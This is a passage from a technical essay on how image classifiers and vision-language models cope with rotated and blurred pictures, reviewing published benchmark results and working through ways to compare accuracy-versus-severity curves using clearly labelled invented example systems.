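Rotating a photograph rearranges its pixels, so rotating it back recovers nearly everything. But when the object itself rotates in depth, some surfaces come into view and others are hidden. For example, a photograph of a bus from underneath doesn't show the windows, so rearranging its pixels can't recover them.

*Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, presented by Abbas and Deny at the AAAI conference in 2023, tested 38 networks on 27,540 computer-generated pictures of 17 objects, each rotated about one of three axes and placed on one of three backgrounds. Abbas and Deny generated every view afresh, so the objects had no interpolation blur or missing corners. Accuracy was between 14.5% and 45.5% lower on other views than on views within 10 degrees of upright, with an average drop of 29.5%. Rotation in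 depth was only slightly harder than rotation in the picture plane for most networks, and a 90-degree rotation in depth was the hardest.

A version of SWAG trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures had the best ImageNet score, 88.55%, but a version of Noisy Student trained on only 300 million pictures was more robust to unusual poses. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training included rotated and slanted pictures, while SWAG's included only cropping and flipping. Noisy Student was very robust when the whole picture was rotated but less so when the object was rotated in depth, so training on rotated pictures solved only part of the problem. More data did not guarantee robustness either, because a smaller Noisy Student network trained on the same pictures did no better than many networks trained on far fewer.

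The background also affected performance. Weaker networks did better when only the object was rotated, whereas the best networks did better when the background was rotated with it. Abbas and Deny conclude that the upright background helped the weaker networks, while the mismatch between object and background hurt the best ones. Which of two networks does better can therefore depend on whether the whole image is rotated or only the object.

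The size of the drops is partly due to the study's design. Abbas and Deny chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, which left more room for accuracy to fall. They had no human scores for comparison and acknowledge that a jeep seen from below could be any sort of car. On frames from videos that people filmed while walking around objects, average accuracy was only 5.2% lower than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, probably because the people filming rarely captured the strangest views.

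Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied what a network learns from seeing an object from several angles. They generated up to 10,000 bent paperclips, trained networks to tell them apart from a few views around one axis, and tested the networks on views around all three axes. Networks trained on one or two views recognised a paperclip only from similar angles. Networks trained on three or more also recognised it from angles in between, so they were doing more than matching the nearest view. But they failed when the paperclip was rotated around a new axis, which they would not have done if they had reconstructed its full three-dimensional shape. The results for chairs were similar.

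Siddiqui and colleagues then added random rotations in the picture plane to the training. This improved recognition of paperclips rotated in that plane but had no effect on recognition of those rotated about one of the axes in depth, which agrees with the result for Noisy Student. Networks trained only on views within 30 degrees of the front still failed beyond that range, even with as many as 21 views, so a developer would do better to spread the views all the way around the object.

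A system that represents three-dimensional shape can do much better on new orientations. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Monty, which moves a small simulated sensor over an object and records the position, slope and curvature of each patch of surface. To recognise an object, it calculates which rotation would make the current patch match a stored one, then checks that rotation against further patches. After learning 77 household objects from 14 orientations each, Monty identified 98.6% correctly in those orientations and 93.0% in new random ones. In the new orientations, its median error in estimating the object's rotation was 4.5 degrees.

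The loss of 5.6 points is much smaller than those in Abbas and Deny's study, but the tasks were very different. Monty had depth measurements, which an ordinary photograph doesn't provide, and it saw the same 77 objects in training and testing, without backgrounds. Its own developers ran the tests. In a separate comparison, they trained vision transformers on single colour-and-depth images of the same objects and restricted Monty to one viewpoint. A transformer with no earlier training did much worse than Monty. One that had already trained on 14 million pictures named objects about as well as Monty but estimated their rotation less accurately. The developers didn't add rotated copies of the images when training the transformers, which kept the data equal but excluded the simplest remedy.

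### Current vision-language models

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and reply in text. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) turned photographs counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked such models to choose the angle. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a subset of 50 photographs. Guessing would give 25%.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
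| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |

GPT-5's scores at 90 and 270 degrees add up to 100%, as one would expect from a model that always noticed when a photograph was on its side but guessed which way it had been turned. The human scores are slightly inflated because Niu and colleagues discarded photographs that at least two of their three human evaluators got wrong.

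Extra training on 1,000 photographs brought Qwen-2.5-VL-7B to about 80% at 180 degrees, but any gain at 90 degrees came with a loss at 270. Voting worked better for GPT-4o. Niu and colleagues turned each photograph by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked the model for the rotation of each copy, subtracted the added angle from each answer and took the most common result. One copy was always upright and another upside down, and the model was reliable on both, so those two answers usually agreed. It scored between 80% and 88% at every angle. Voting takes four times the computation and works only if the photograph can have just four orientations.

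RotBench measures whether a model can name the rotation, not whether it recognises what is in the picture, so a perfectly invariant classifier would score only 25%. A low score matters more to a developer who wants to straighten pictures before classifying them, because a model that confuses 90 degrees with 270 would leave the picture upside down.

Niu and colleagues suggested that the visual encoder, the part that converts a picture into numbers for the language model, might not provide enough information about rotation. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) found evidence against this. A simple linear formula applied to the encoder's numbers recovered the rotation of a picture or object to within 3 degrees. The difficulty must therefore arise later, when the model uses this information to produce an answer.

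Predicting the effect of a rotation is harder still. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) asked models what a piece of text would look like upside down. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right at most 1.75% of the time with any of five wordings of the question, including one that explained the rule. For rotation in depth, *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) gave a model a tool for turning objects and up to 12 attempts to match a target view. The model succeeded on 14 of 80 pairs of pictures. VGGT, a transformer built to extract geometry from pictures, succeeded on 41, so the transformer architecture itself is not the obstacle.

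Models do better when they don't have to describe the rotation. *GeoBench* (2025) reports that tilting geometry diagrams by up to 20 degrees barely changed the scores of several Qwen models. On some tasks this is weak evidence of robustness, because the models did equally well without the diagram. On one task, however, including the diagram raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 39% to 88%, so the model was using the diagram and could tolerate a small tilt.

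Qiu and colleagues gave models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.5% of pairs of photographs, 92.3% of pairs of sketches and 75.6% of pairs of handwritten characters from many scripts. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 92.7%, 86.5% and 76.9%. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to almost every pair, so it scored about 50% on all three. The question itself caused part of the difficulty, since models did better when asked only whether the two pictures showed the same object.

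Qiu and colleagues conclude that models rely on familiar content more than on geometry. But their comparison between photographs and characters is not quite fair. Two different photographs usually differ in colour, so a model can reject a false match without considering rotation, whereas two characters may differ by a single stroke. The study also rotated characters by 10 to 90 degrees on a plain white background, but rotated photographs only by multiples of 90 degrees, to avoid empty corners. GPT-5.2's 99.5% on photographs therefore doesn't cover the smaller tilts that a camera on a rolling boat would produce.

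## Why systems differ when images are blurred

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, whereas rotation moves pixels to new places. Suppose the brightness along a row of pixels runs 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, making dark and light stripes two pixels wide. Averaging each pixel with the one on either side gives ⅓ ⅓ ⅔ ⅔ ⅓ ⅓ ⅔ ⅔. The stripes remain, but the difference between light and dark is a third of what it was. If each stripe were ten pixels wide, the same averaging would change only the pixels next to a stripe's edge.

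With the bell-curve weights of a Gaussian blur of width σ, the effect is simplest for stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly as cos(2πfx), where x is the position and f the number of cycles per pixel. The blurred value at x is the weighted average of cos(2πf(x + u)) over all offsets u. Because the weights are the same on both sides, this equals the original wave multiplied by the average of cos(2πfu), which is

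exp(−2π²σ²f²).

The stripes stay where they were but keep only that share of their contrast.

| Blur width σ | Stripes repeating every 20 pixels (f = 0.05) | Every 10 pixels (f = 0.1) | Every 4 pixels (f = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 95% | 82% | 29% |
| 2 pixels | 82% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 3 pixels | 64% | 17% | 0.002% |
| 4 pixels | 45% | 4% | practically 0 |

Any photograph is a sum of such waves at different frequencies and angles, so blur acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse patterns and removes fine ones. According to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), blur removes fine edges, small print and surface texture but mostly keeps the layout of the scene and the rough form of objects. Dividing by the same factor would in theory restore the stripes, but picture files usually store only 256 levels of brightness.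 At a blur of 3 pixels, four-pixel stripes that once ran from black to white would differ by about 0.004 of one level, and rounding would erase them.

### Fine and coarse evidence

Networks can name objects from coarse or fine detail alone. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs after filtering out nearly all the fine detail or nearly all the coarse detail. When only the coarsest patterns were left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, yet accuracy was over 30%. Accuracy was over 50% when the pictures kept only fine patterns that people can barely see. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

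Suppose A recognises cats mostly by their fur and B mostly by the outline of the head and ears. Both methods work on sharp photographs. If the fur repeats every four pixels, a blur of 1 pixel removes 71% of its contrast but hardly changes an outline 100 pixels across. This would explain why A loses 14 points at that level and B only 4. It might also explain A's lead under rotation, since fur tilted by 60 degrees still looks like fur, but a head tilted that far has an unusual outline. This one difference could therefore account for both the blur and the rotation results, although the scores alone don't prove it.

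Yin and colleagues trained several copies of the same network design on CIFAR-10, and two of them were almost equally accurate on clean pictures. One had random noise added to its training pictures. The other had a high-pass filter in front of it, which removed the coarsest patterns. Their accuracy on clean pictures differed by 0.09 percentage points, or nine of the 10,000 pictures in the test set. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five severities for each corruption.

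| Test pictures | Standard training | Training with noise | High-pass filter | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 64.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 72.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 88.1 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 78.1 | 69.2 | 95.3 |

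The noise-trained network leads the high-pass network by about 15 points under Gaussian blur and trails it by 16 in fog. Unlike A and B, the two also have different average scores over the benchmark's 15 corruptions, 82.9% for the noise-trained network and 67.5% for the high-pass one.

Compared with standard training, noise training gained 6 points on Gaussian blur but lost 18 on fog and 25 on low contrast. Yin and colleagues attribute this to frequency. The added noise is equally strong at every frequency, but photographs contain much more coarse variation than fine, so the noise obscures fine detail first. The network therefore learns to rely on coarse patterns and loses less when blur removes the fine ones. It loses more under fog and low contrast, which mostly change coarse patterns. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits another 2019 study,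 by Tsuzuku and Sato, with a similar account of networks' sensitivity to different frequencies.

Frequency doesn't explain everything, though. Noise training slightly lowered accuracy under defocus and motion blur, which also remove fine detail. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy on the thickest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the standard network. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse detail, because photographs consist mostly of coarse patterns.

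A gain on blur also does not always require a loss elsewhere. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of alterations to the training pictures, improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, even after Yin and colleagues took out the alterations that changed brightness and contrast. Its designers had tuned it only for clean accuracy. However, it made the network more sensitive to noise at some frequencies. Simply discarding fine detail causes a larger loss. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that methods that do this reduce accuracy on clean pictures considerably, and the network with the low-pass filter was 4 points below the standard one.

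### Texture and shape

The guess that A relies on fur and B on outlines comes from a much-cited experiment. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used software to repaint one picture in the style of another, making, for example, a cat-shaped object with elephant skin. Ten people and four convolutional networks assigned each of 1,280 such pictures to one of 16 classes. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other networks. These percentages exclude a substantial fraction of answers that matched neither.

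Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. This network classified images by shape 81% of the time, and it coped better than the standard network with almost every distortion they tried, but not with blur. On ImageNet-C it made more errors than the standard network under defocus, motion and zoom blur, and fewer only under frosted-glass blur. Part of the reason is that it was less accurate on clean pictures, at 60.2% compared with 76.1%. Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that paintings contain many sharp edges and that the network learned to depend on them.

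Evidence of shape can include fine detail, such as a crisp outline, which blur weakens along with the fur. If B recognised cats by thin, sharp outlines, it might do no better under blur than A. Training on ordinary and repainted pictures together gave a better compromise. The resulting network had 74.6% clean accuracy and made fewer errors than the standard network under defocus, motion and frosted-glass blur, though slightly more under zoom blur.

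Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. They point out that the repainted pictures carried over some shape and colour along with the texture. The texture also covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in networks that add up evidence from the whole picture. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouette of each class, which may have nudged them towards shape.

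Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of evidence at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but spares strong edges. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt the shape of parts. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed, 83% with the coarse shuffle and only 28% with the fine one. People kept 76% with the fine shuffle. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62%, so the weakness was not inherent in the architecture.

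The fine shuffle also creates many false edges where the pieces meet, so some of the fall to 28% may come from these edges rather than from lost shape. Most of the pictures were also ones that a ResNet-50 had already classified with great confidence. Even so, the 80% is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network needs texture. The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because a system can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognize objects without it when it is faint. Blur makes texture faint, so the second experiment is more relevant here. Burgert and colleagues also cite follow-up studies in which training affected the preference for texture more than the network's design did, and in which neither a texture nor a shape preference reliably predicted performance on new kinds of data.

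They had a good reason not to use Gaussian blur as their main test, since it removes shape as well as texture. By their measures, a Gaussian blur of 2 pixels left 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape in a sample of ImageNet pictures, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. A's steep fall in accuracy under blur could therefore come from reliance on texture, on the shape of small parts, or on both. Testing A on photographs with smoothed surfaces and intact edges would help distinguish these explanations.

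### Does training on one distortion help with another?

Before the texture experiment, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three networks on twelve ways of degrading a picture. They recorded 82,880 human responses to pictures shown for a fifth of a second. Gaussian blur widths went up to 40 pixels on pictures about 224 pixels across. The networks matched people when only the colours changed, but people did better on all the other degradations, by a wide margin for blur, noise and rotation. As pictures got worse, the networks also gave a few answers far too often. For example, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture a bottle under strong noise.

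The researchers then trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several distortions. Each network easily beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but the training generally didn't help with other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, was close to guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. Training on eight distortions at once worked for those eight, but when the researchers left one of the two noises out of the training, accuracy on it stayed between 11% and 14%. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

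Later experiments make this look less like a general rule. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of the corruptions in their benchmark and tested each on the one left out. Accuracy under unseen Gaussian blur was 94.5%, versus 72.7% with standard training. The training set included defocus and zoom blur, which remove much the same detail. Accuracy in unseen fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. But accuracy under unseen impulse noise, a close relative of salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 54% to 90%, so training can transfer between noises too. The 2018 test was probably harder, because Geirhos and colleagues cut the contrast to 30% before adding noise.

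In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) imitated peripheral vision by making images progressively blurrier and less colourful away from a chosen point. They report that networks trained on these images were up to 25% more accurate on perturbed data, including adversarial attacks and corruptions other than blur.

A developer can make a network more reliable on blurred images with fairly little extra training. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) found that networks trained on sharp photographs became unreliable on blurred ones, but that a short period of extra training on blurred examples helped a lot, and ordinary designs could learn to handle many kinds of blur. The extra training should probably mix sharp and blurred pictures. In *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019), a network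 that trained on a mixture throughout did better than one that first spent 250 passes on blurred pictures alone, even though both then had the same 500 passes on the mixture. A's developer could try this first, then check that A hadn't lost accuracy on clean images or its lead under rotation.

### Kinds of blur, and how accuracy falls

An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc, so a defocused pixel is a roughly even average over a disc of some radius R. Gaussian blur always reduces contrast more for finer patterns, but under defocus, contrast reaches zero at about 0.61/R cycles per pixel, and slightly finer patterns reappear faintly with light and dark swapped. With a radius of 4 pixels, stripes that repeat every 6.6 pixels vanish, while those that repeat every 5 pixels keep 13% of their contrast in reverse.

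Motion blur averages pixels along a line. If the camera moves 8 pixels sideways during the exposure, vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels disappear, but horizontal stripes are unaffected. The damage therefore depends on the direction of movement as well as its length. Because types of blur differ in this way, results for one don't always carry over to another. In Yin and colleagues' results, noise training made the network more robust to Gaussian blur but less robust to motion blur.

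Accuracy also falls in different ways as severity rises. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) applied ten manipulations at ten levels to 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and tested five networks that had no special training for these manipulations. As Gaussian blur increased to a width of 10 pixels, accuracy fell in roughly a straight line and then levelled off far above chance. Most other manipulations reduced accuracy further, and their curves had different shapes. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster when a single large patch covered part of the picture, but it fell quickly and then levelled off when many small patches covered the same area.

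The levelling off under Gaussian blur makes sense because the filter removes fine detail but leaves most of the coarse detail. Even at a width of 10 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 82% of its contrast. Once the fine detail has gone, further blur removes little of the coarse detail, so the accuracy of a network that can use it stops falling for a while. The invented scores for A show a similar slowdown, with losses of 14, 12, 10 and 8 points at successive levels, whereas B loses 4 points at each level. B's lead would shrink if A levelled off at wider blurs while B kept falling, and the results up to 4 pixels don't rule this out.

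### Current vision-language models

Even mild blur makes vision-language models less accurate. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models on 133 altered versions of two sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures. On the more visual set, MMBench, the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points across nine of the models, whereas the strongest darkening lowered it by 1.6, even though the blurred picture looks much less damaged to a person. *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (2025) tested several older models under Gaussian, defocus, motion and zoom blur, and found that good results on clean pictures didn't guarantee good results on degraded ones.

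In Saxena and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both scored 88.4% on MMBench with clean pictures. Across all 133 alterations, Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell by at most 26.3 points and Molmo2-8B's by at most 33.9. On the mildest versions, Molmo2-8B did slightly better, falling by at most 6.3 points compared with 7.0 for Qwen3-VL-4B. These figures are each model's worst result from any type of alteration, so they don't show which model copes better with blur.

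Models can also guess many of the answers from the words of the question. Without pictures, both models got about 40% of MMBench right. On the harder set, MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with pictures and 24.4% without, so even destroying the picture completely might lower its score by only about 7 points. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each drop in accuracy by the accuracy that the picture contributes, so that 100% means the model has lost everything it gained from the picture. This problem arises only for models that also read text, since an image classifier such as A has no question to guess from.

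Stable answers under blur can be a bad sign. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied increasing Gaussian blur to pictures from twelve benchmarks and tested two Qwen models and one LLaVA model. Many answers stayed the same through all seven levels of blur, even when outlines were no longer distinguishable. On those questions, the models can't have been making full use of the detail that blur removed. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning* treats a fall in accuracy under blur as evidence that a model uses the detail in the picture. That is reasonable for its charts, where blur can make the labels illegible to any system. But a bus in a blurred photograph is often still recognisable, and a wrong answer is then a failure.

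Evidence on what makes a model robust to blur is mixed. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a Gaussian blur of 2 pixels did not reduce the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but it reduced that of a 3-billion-parameter version by 4 points and that of a compressed copy of the larger model by 3. The test used only 100 pictures, all from questions that the models had answered correctly when the pictures were sharp, so a 4-point drop is four pictures. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance*, the ranking of the 3-billion and 7-billion versions varied by benchmark. Saxena and colleagues also conclude that the number of parameters doesn't determine robustness.

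More training data may help, though the evidence for this usually involves other changes too. In the seed experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 under motion blur, but it was both larger and trained on more pictures, so the comparison can't separate the effect of data from that of size.

Input resolution matters because a model usually resizes a picture before processing it. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, resampling and geometric distortion, including an alteration that enlarges the picture, caused some of the largest losses, up to 34 points. A higher input resolution lets a model use finer detail, which can raise clean accuracy but leaves more for blur to remove. The effect of blur also depends on whether it is applied before or after resizing. If someone blurs a 1,000-pixel photograph by 4 pixels and the classifier then shrinks it to 224 pixels,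 the blur shrinks to about 0.9 pixels. If the photograph is shrunk first, the blur stays at 4 pixels. If the widths in the table for A and B refer to the classifier's own pixels, A would score about 67% in the first case and 36% in the second.

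## Robustness profiles and comparison within one dimension

A severity curve plots a system's accuracy against the severity of one perturbation. A system's robustness profile is the set of its severity curves. A and B each have a profile of two curves, one for rotation and one for blur.

To make a curve, a tester chooses a dimension, a range of severities and the size of the steps. The range has to be wide enough for systems to differ, since A and B would look nearly the same if it stopped at 5 degrees of rotation, but not so wide that both end up guessing. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) set five levels for each of six artificial distortions so that accuracy would fall gradually from almost perfect to the level of guessing. At the top level, either people or the vision transformer ViT-B could only guess. Smaller steps are worth the extra computation where accuracy falls fastest,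 because a straight line between two distant points is a poor guide to the accuracy between them.

The tester then applies every severity to the same photographs and runs every system on all the resulting images. If the photographs were different at each angle, errors caused by an unusually hard batch at 30 degrees would look like an effect of the angle.

Each point on a profile also needs a confidence interval. With 1,000 photographs, the 95% intervals at 60 degrees are 72% ± 2.8 percentage points for A and 40% ± 3.0 for B. Li and colleagues used 4,368 photographs at each level so that a difference of 3 percentage points between models would be statistically significant. Comparing these intervals usually makes a difference between points on a profile look less certain than it is, as it does for two systems tested on the same photographs.

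### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

ImageNet-C was for years the standard benchmark of this kind. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The main benchmark includes neither rotation nor Gaussian blur, the two dimensions on which A and B differ. Its closest corruption to rotation is elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of a picture. Gaussian blur appears only as one of four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for developers to use while tuning a system.

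Hendrycks and Dietterich score errors instead of correct answers. Let E(s, c) be the share of pictures that a classifier gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities and AlexNet is an image network from 2012 that serves as the baseline. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. The relative corruption error counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

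Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean].

Suppose a baseline classifier got 40% of upright photographs wrong, and 50, 60, 70 and 80% at the four angles in the table for A and B. Over those four angles, the baseline's errors add up to 260, A's to 22 + 24 + 26 + 28 = 100, and B's to 180. A's corruption error for rotation is then 100/260, or 38%, and B's is 69%. Summed over the same angles, rotation adds 20 points of error to A, 100 to B and 100 to the baseline, so A's relative corruption error is 20% and B's is 100%. Within one dimension, the baseline can't change the order of two systems, because both scores have the same divisor. The baseline matters only when averaging over different corruptions.

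Progress up to 2019 looked very different on the two measures. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, so on average it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted pictures. Its relative mCE was 105.0%, so corruption added slightly more errors to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement came from better accuracy on clean pictures.

ImageNet-P, their companion benchmark, does include rotation among its ten perturbations, along with tilting, shifting and resizing. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which the picture changes slightly from one frame to the next. The score is the flip probability, which is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames that receive different labels. For noise, each frame is compared with the first instead. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had a flip probability of 15.6% when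 pictures gradually changed size, or nearly five label changes over 30 steps.

Flip probability can't replace a severity curve for rotation. It measures whether labels stay the same, not whether they are right, and its rotation steps are too small to show what happens at 60 degrees. Some networks also ranked differently on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, made one network more robust to the corruptions in ImageNet-C but less robust to the perturbations in ImageNet-P.

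### Four ways to compare two curves

There are at least four ways to compare systems within one dimension. One system dominates another if it is at least as accurate at every severity tested and more accurate at one or more. Average accuracy over a range of severities is the area under the accuracy curve divided by the width of the range. A threshold criterion compares the severities at which accuracy falls below some acceptable level. The retained share is accuracy at a given severity divided by clean accuracy. The table applies these criteria to A and B under rotation, using linear interpolation between the measured points.

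| Criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | dominates B | |
| Area under the curve, 0° to 60° | 76% | 60% |
| Angle at which accuracy falls below 75% | 37.5° | 7.5° |
| Share of clean accuracy retained at 60° | 90% | 50% |

All four favour A under rotation and B under blur. The areas differ a little from the earlier averages of 75% and 55% because they include the upright photographs. If the threshold were 65%, B would fall below it at 22.5°, but A would stay above it up to 60°, the steepest angle tested, so A's entry would be "above 60°".

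The agreement between the criteria is expected. If one system dominates another, the area under its curve is larger and it can't cross any threshold earlier. If their clean accuracy is also equal, it retains at least as large a share of that accuracy at every severity. The criteria can therefore disagree only when clean accuracy differs or the curves cross.

### When clean accuracy differs

A program that answers "cat" to every picture retains 100% of its clean accuracy at every level of blur, though that accuracy may be only 10%.

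Real systems show milder versions of this. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. Detectors were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. RetinaNet scored 35.6 on clean pictures and 17.8 on corrupted ones, while Cascade R-CNN scored 40.4 and 20.1. Cascade R-CNN scored higher on both but retained a slightly smaller share of its clean score, 49.7% compared with RetinaNet's 50.1%.

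The retained share can also rise while the number of points lost to corruption stays about the same. Giving another detector, Faster R-CNN, a stronger image encoder raised its clean score from 36.3 to 41.3 and its corrupted score from 18.2 to 23.4. The detector lost about 18 points with either encoder, but its retained share rose from 50.2% to 56.6%.

Counting lost points instead of shares doesn't solve the problem. In the example from Taori and colleagues, the system that falls from 90% to 76% loses more points than the one that falls from 80% to 75%, but it is still more accurate after the drop. ResNet-50 scores worse than AlexNet on relative mCE for the same reason. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by their average score on corrupted pictures and report the retained share beside it. This order seems right, because someone who has to use a blurred picture cares whether the answer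 is correct, not how well the system would have done on a sharp one.

### When the curves cross

D and E, another invented pair, both score 80% on sharp photographs. As blur increases, D's accuracy falls little at first and then quickly, whereas E's falls a lot at first and then levels off.

| Blur width | 0 pixels | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, % right | 80 | 78 | 66 | 50 | 38 |
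| E, % right | 80 | 62 | 58 | 56 | 54 |

Neither D nor E is more accurate at every level of blur. D has the larger area under its accuracy curve, 63.25% against 60.75%. With a threshold of 60%, D stays above the threshold up to a blur of 2.4 pixels and E only up to 1.5, but with a threshold of 52%, D stays above it up to 2.9 pixels and E beyond 4. The order switches at a threshold of about 57%, the accuracy at which the curves cross. D retains a larger share of its clean accuracy than E at 1 pixel, but a smaller share at 4 pixels.

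A single average hides all this. One remedy is to report each system's lead separately. Averaged over the whole range, counting a lead as zero where the system is behind, D's lead is 5.6 points and E's is 3.1. The difference of 2.5 points is D's advantage in area.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports curves like these for two vision transformers of different sizes. It measures uniform noise on a scale from 0 (no visible damage) to 1 (no visual information left). The larger transformer was more accurate up to about 0.8, but after that its accuracy fell rapidly to well below the smaller one's.

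The same difficulty arose in research on adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting whole curves so that an analysis wouldn't depend on one attack strength. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) argued that scores at single strengths miss properties needed for a reliable comparison.

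### Relabelling the severity scale

The width of a Gaussian blur and the square of that width are both natural measures of its severity. Blurring a picture twice, with widths σ₁ and σ₂, has the same effect as blurring it once with width √(σ₁² + σ₂²), so a blur of 2 pixels equals four blurs of 1 pixel. A tester could just as well label the five levels 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, for the number of one-pixel blurs, without changing the pictures or the answers.

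On this scale, D's area is 55.8% and E's is 57.6%, so E now has the larger area. E leads in the interval between the last two levels, which makes up 7/16 of the new range, compared with a quarter of the old one.

In general, a relabelling replaces each severity s with g(s), where g is an increasing function. The area becomes the integral of accuracy multiplied by g′(s), so the parts of the scale that g stretches count for more. Relabelling doesn't change whether one system dominates another, because the two are still compared on the same pictures at each level. It also doesn't change the order in which systems cross a threshold, since an increasing function preserves order. But it can change ratios. At the 60% threshold, D withstands 1.6 times as much blur as E when blur is measured by width, and 2.5 times as much when it is measured by the number of one-pixel blurs.

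If one system dominates another, it has the larger area on every scale, so changing the scale of the angles could not put B ahead of A on rotation. If the curves cross, a tester can give either system the larger area by stretching the part of the scale where that system leads. The area can therefore decide between two systems when neither dominates only if there is a good reason for the choice of scale.

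One such reason is how often each severity occurs in use. If 70% of a camera's pictures had a blur of 1 pixel and 30% had a blur of 4 pixels, D would be right on 66% of them and E on 59.6%. With the proportions reversed, D would be right on 50% and E on 56.4%. Benchmarks that average equally over five levels also use weights, although their designers may not have had any particular use in mind.

### Severity as people perceive it

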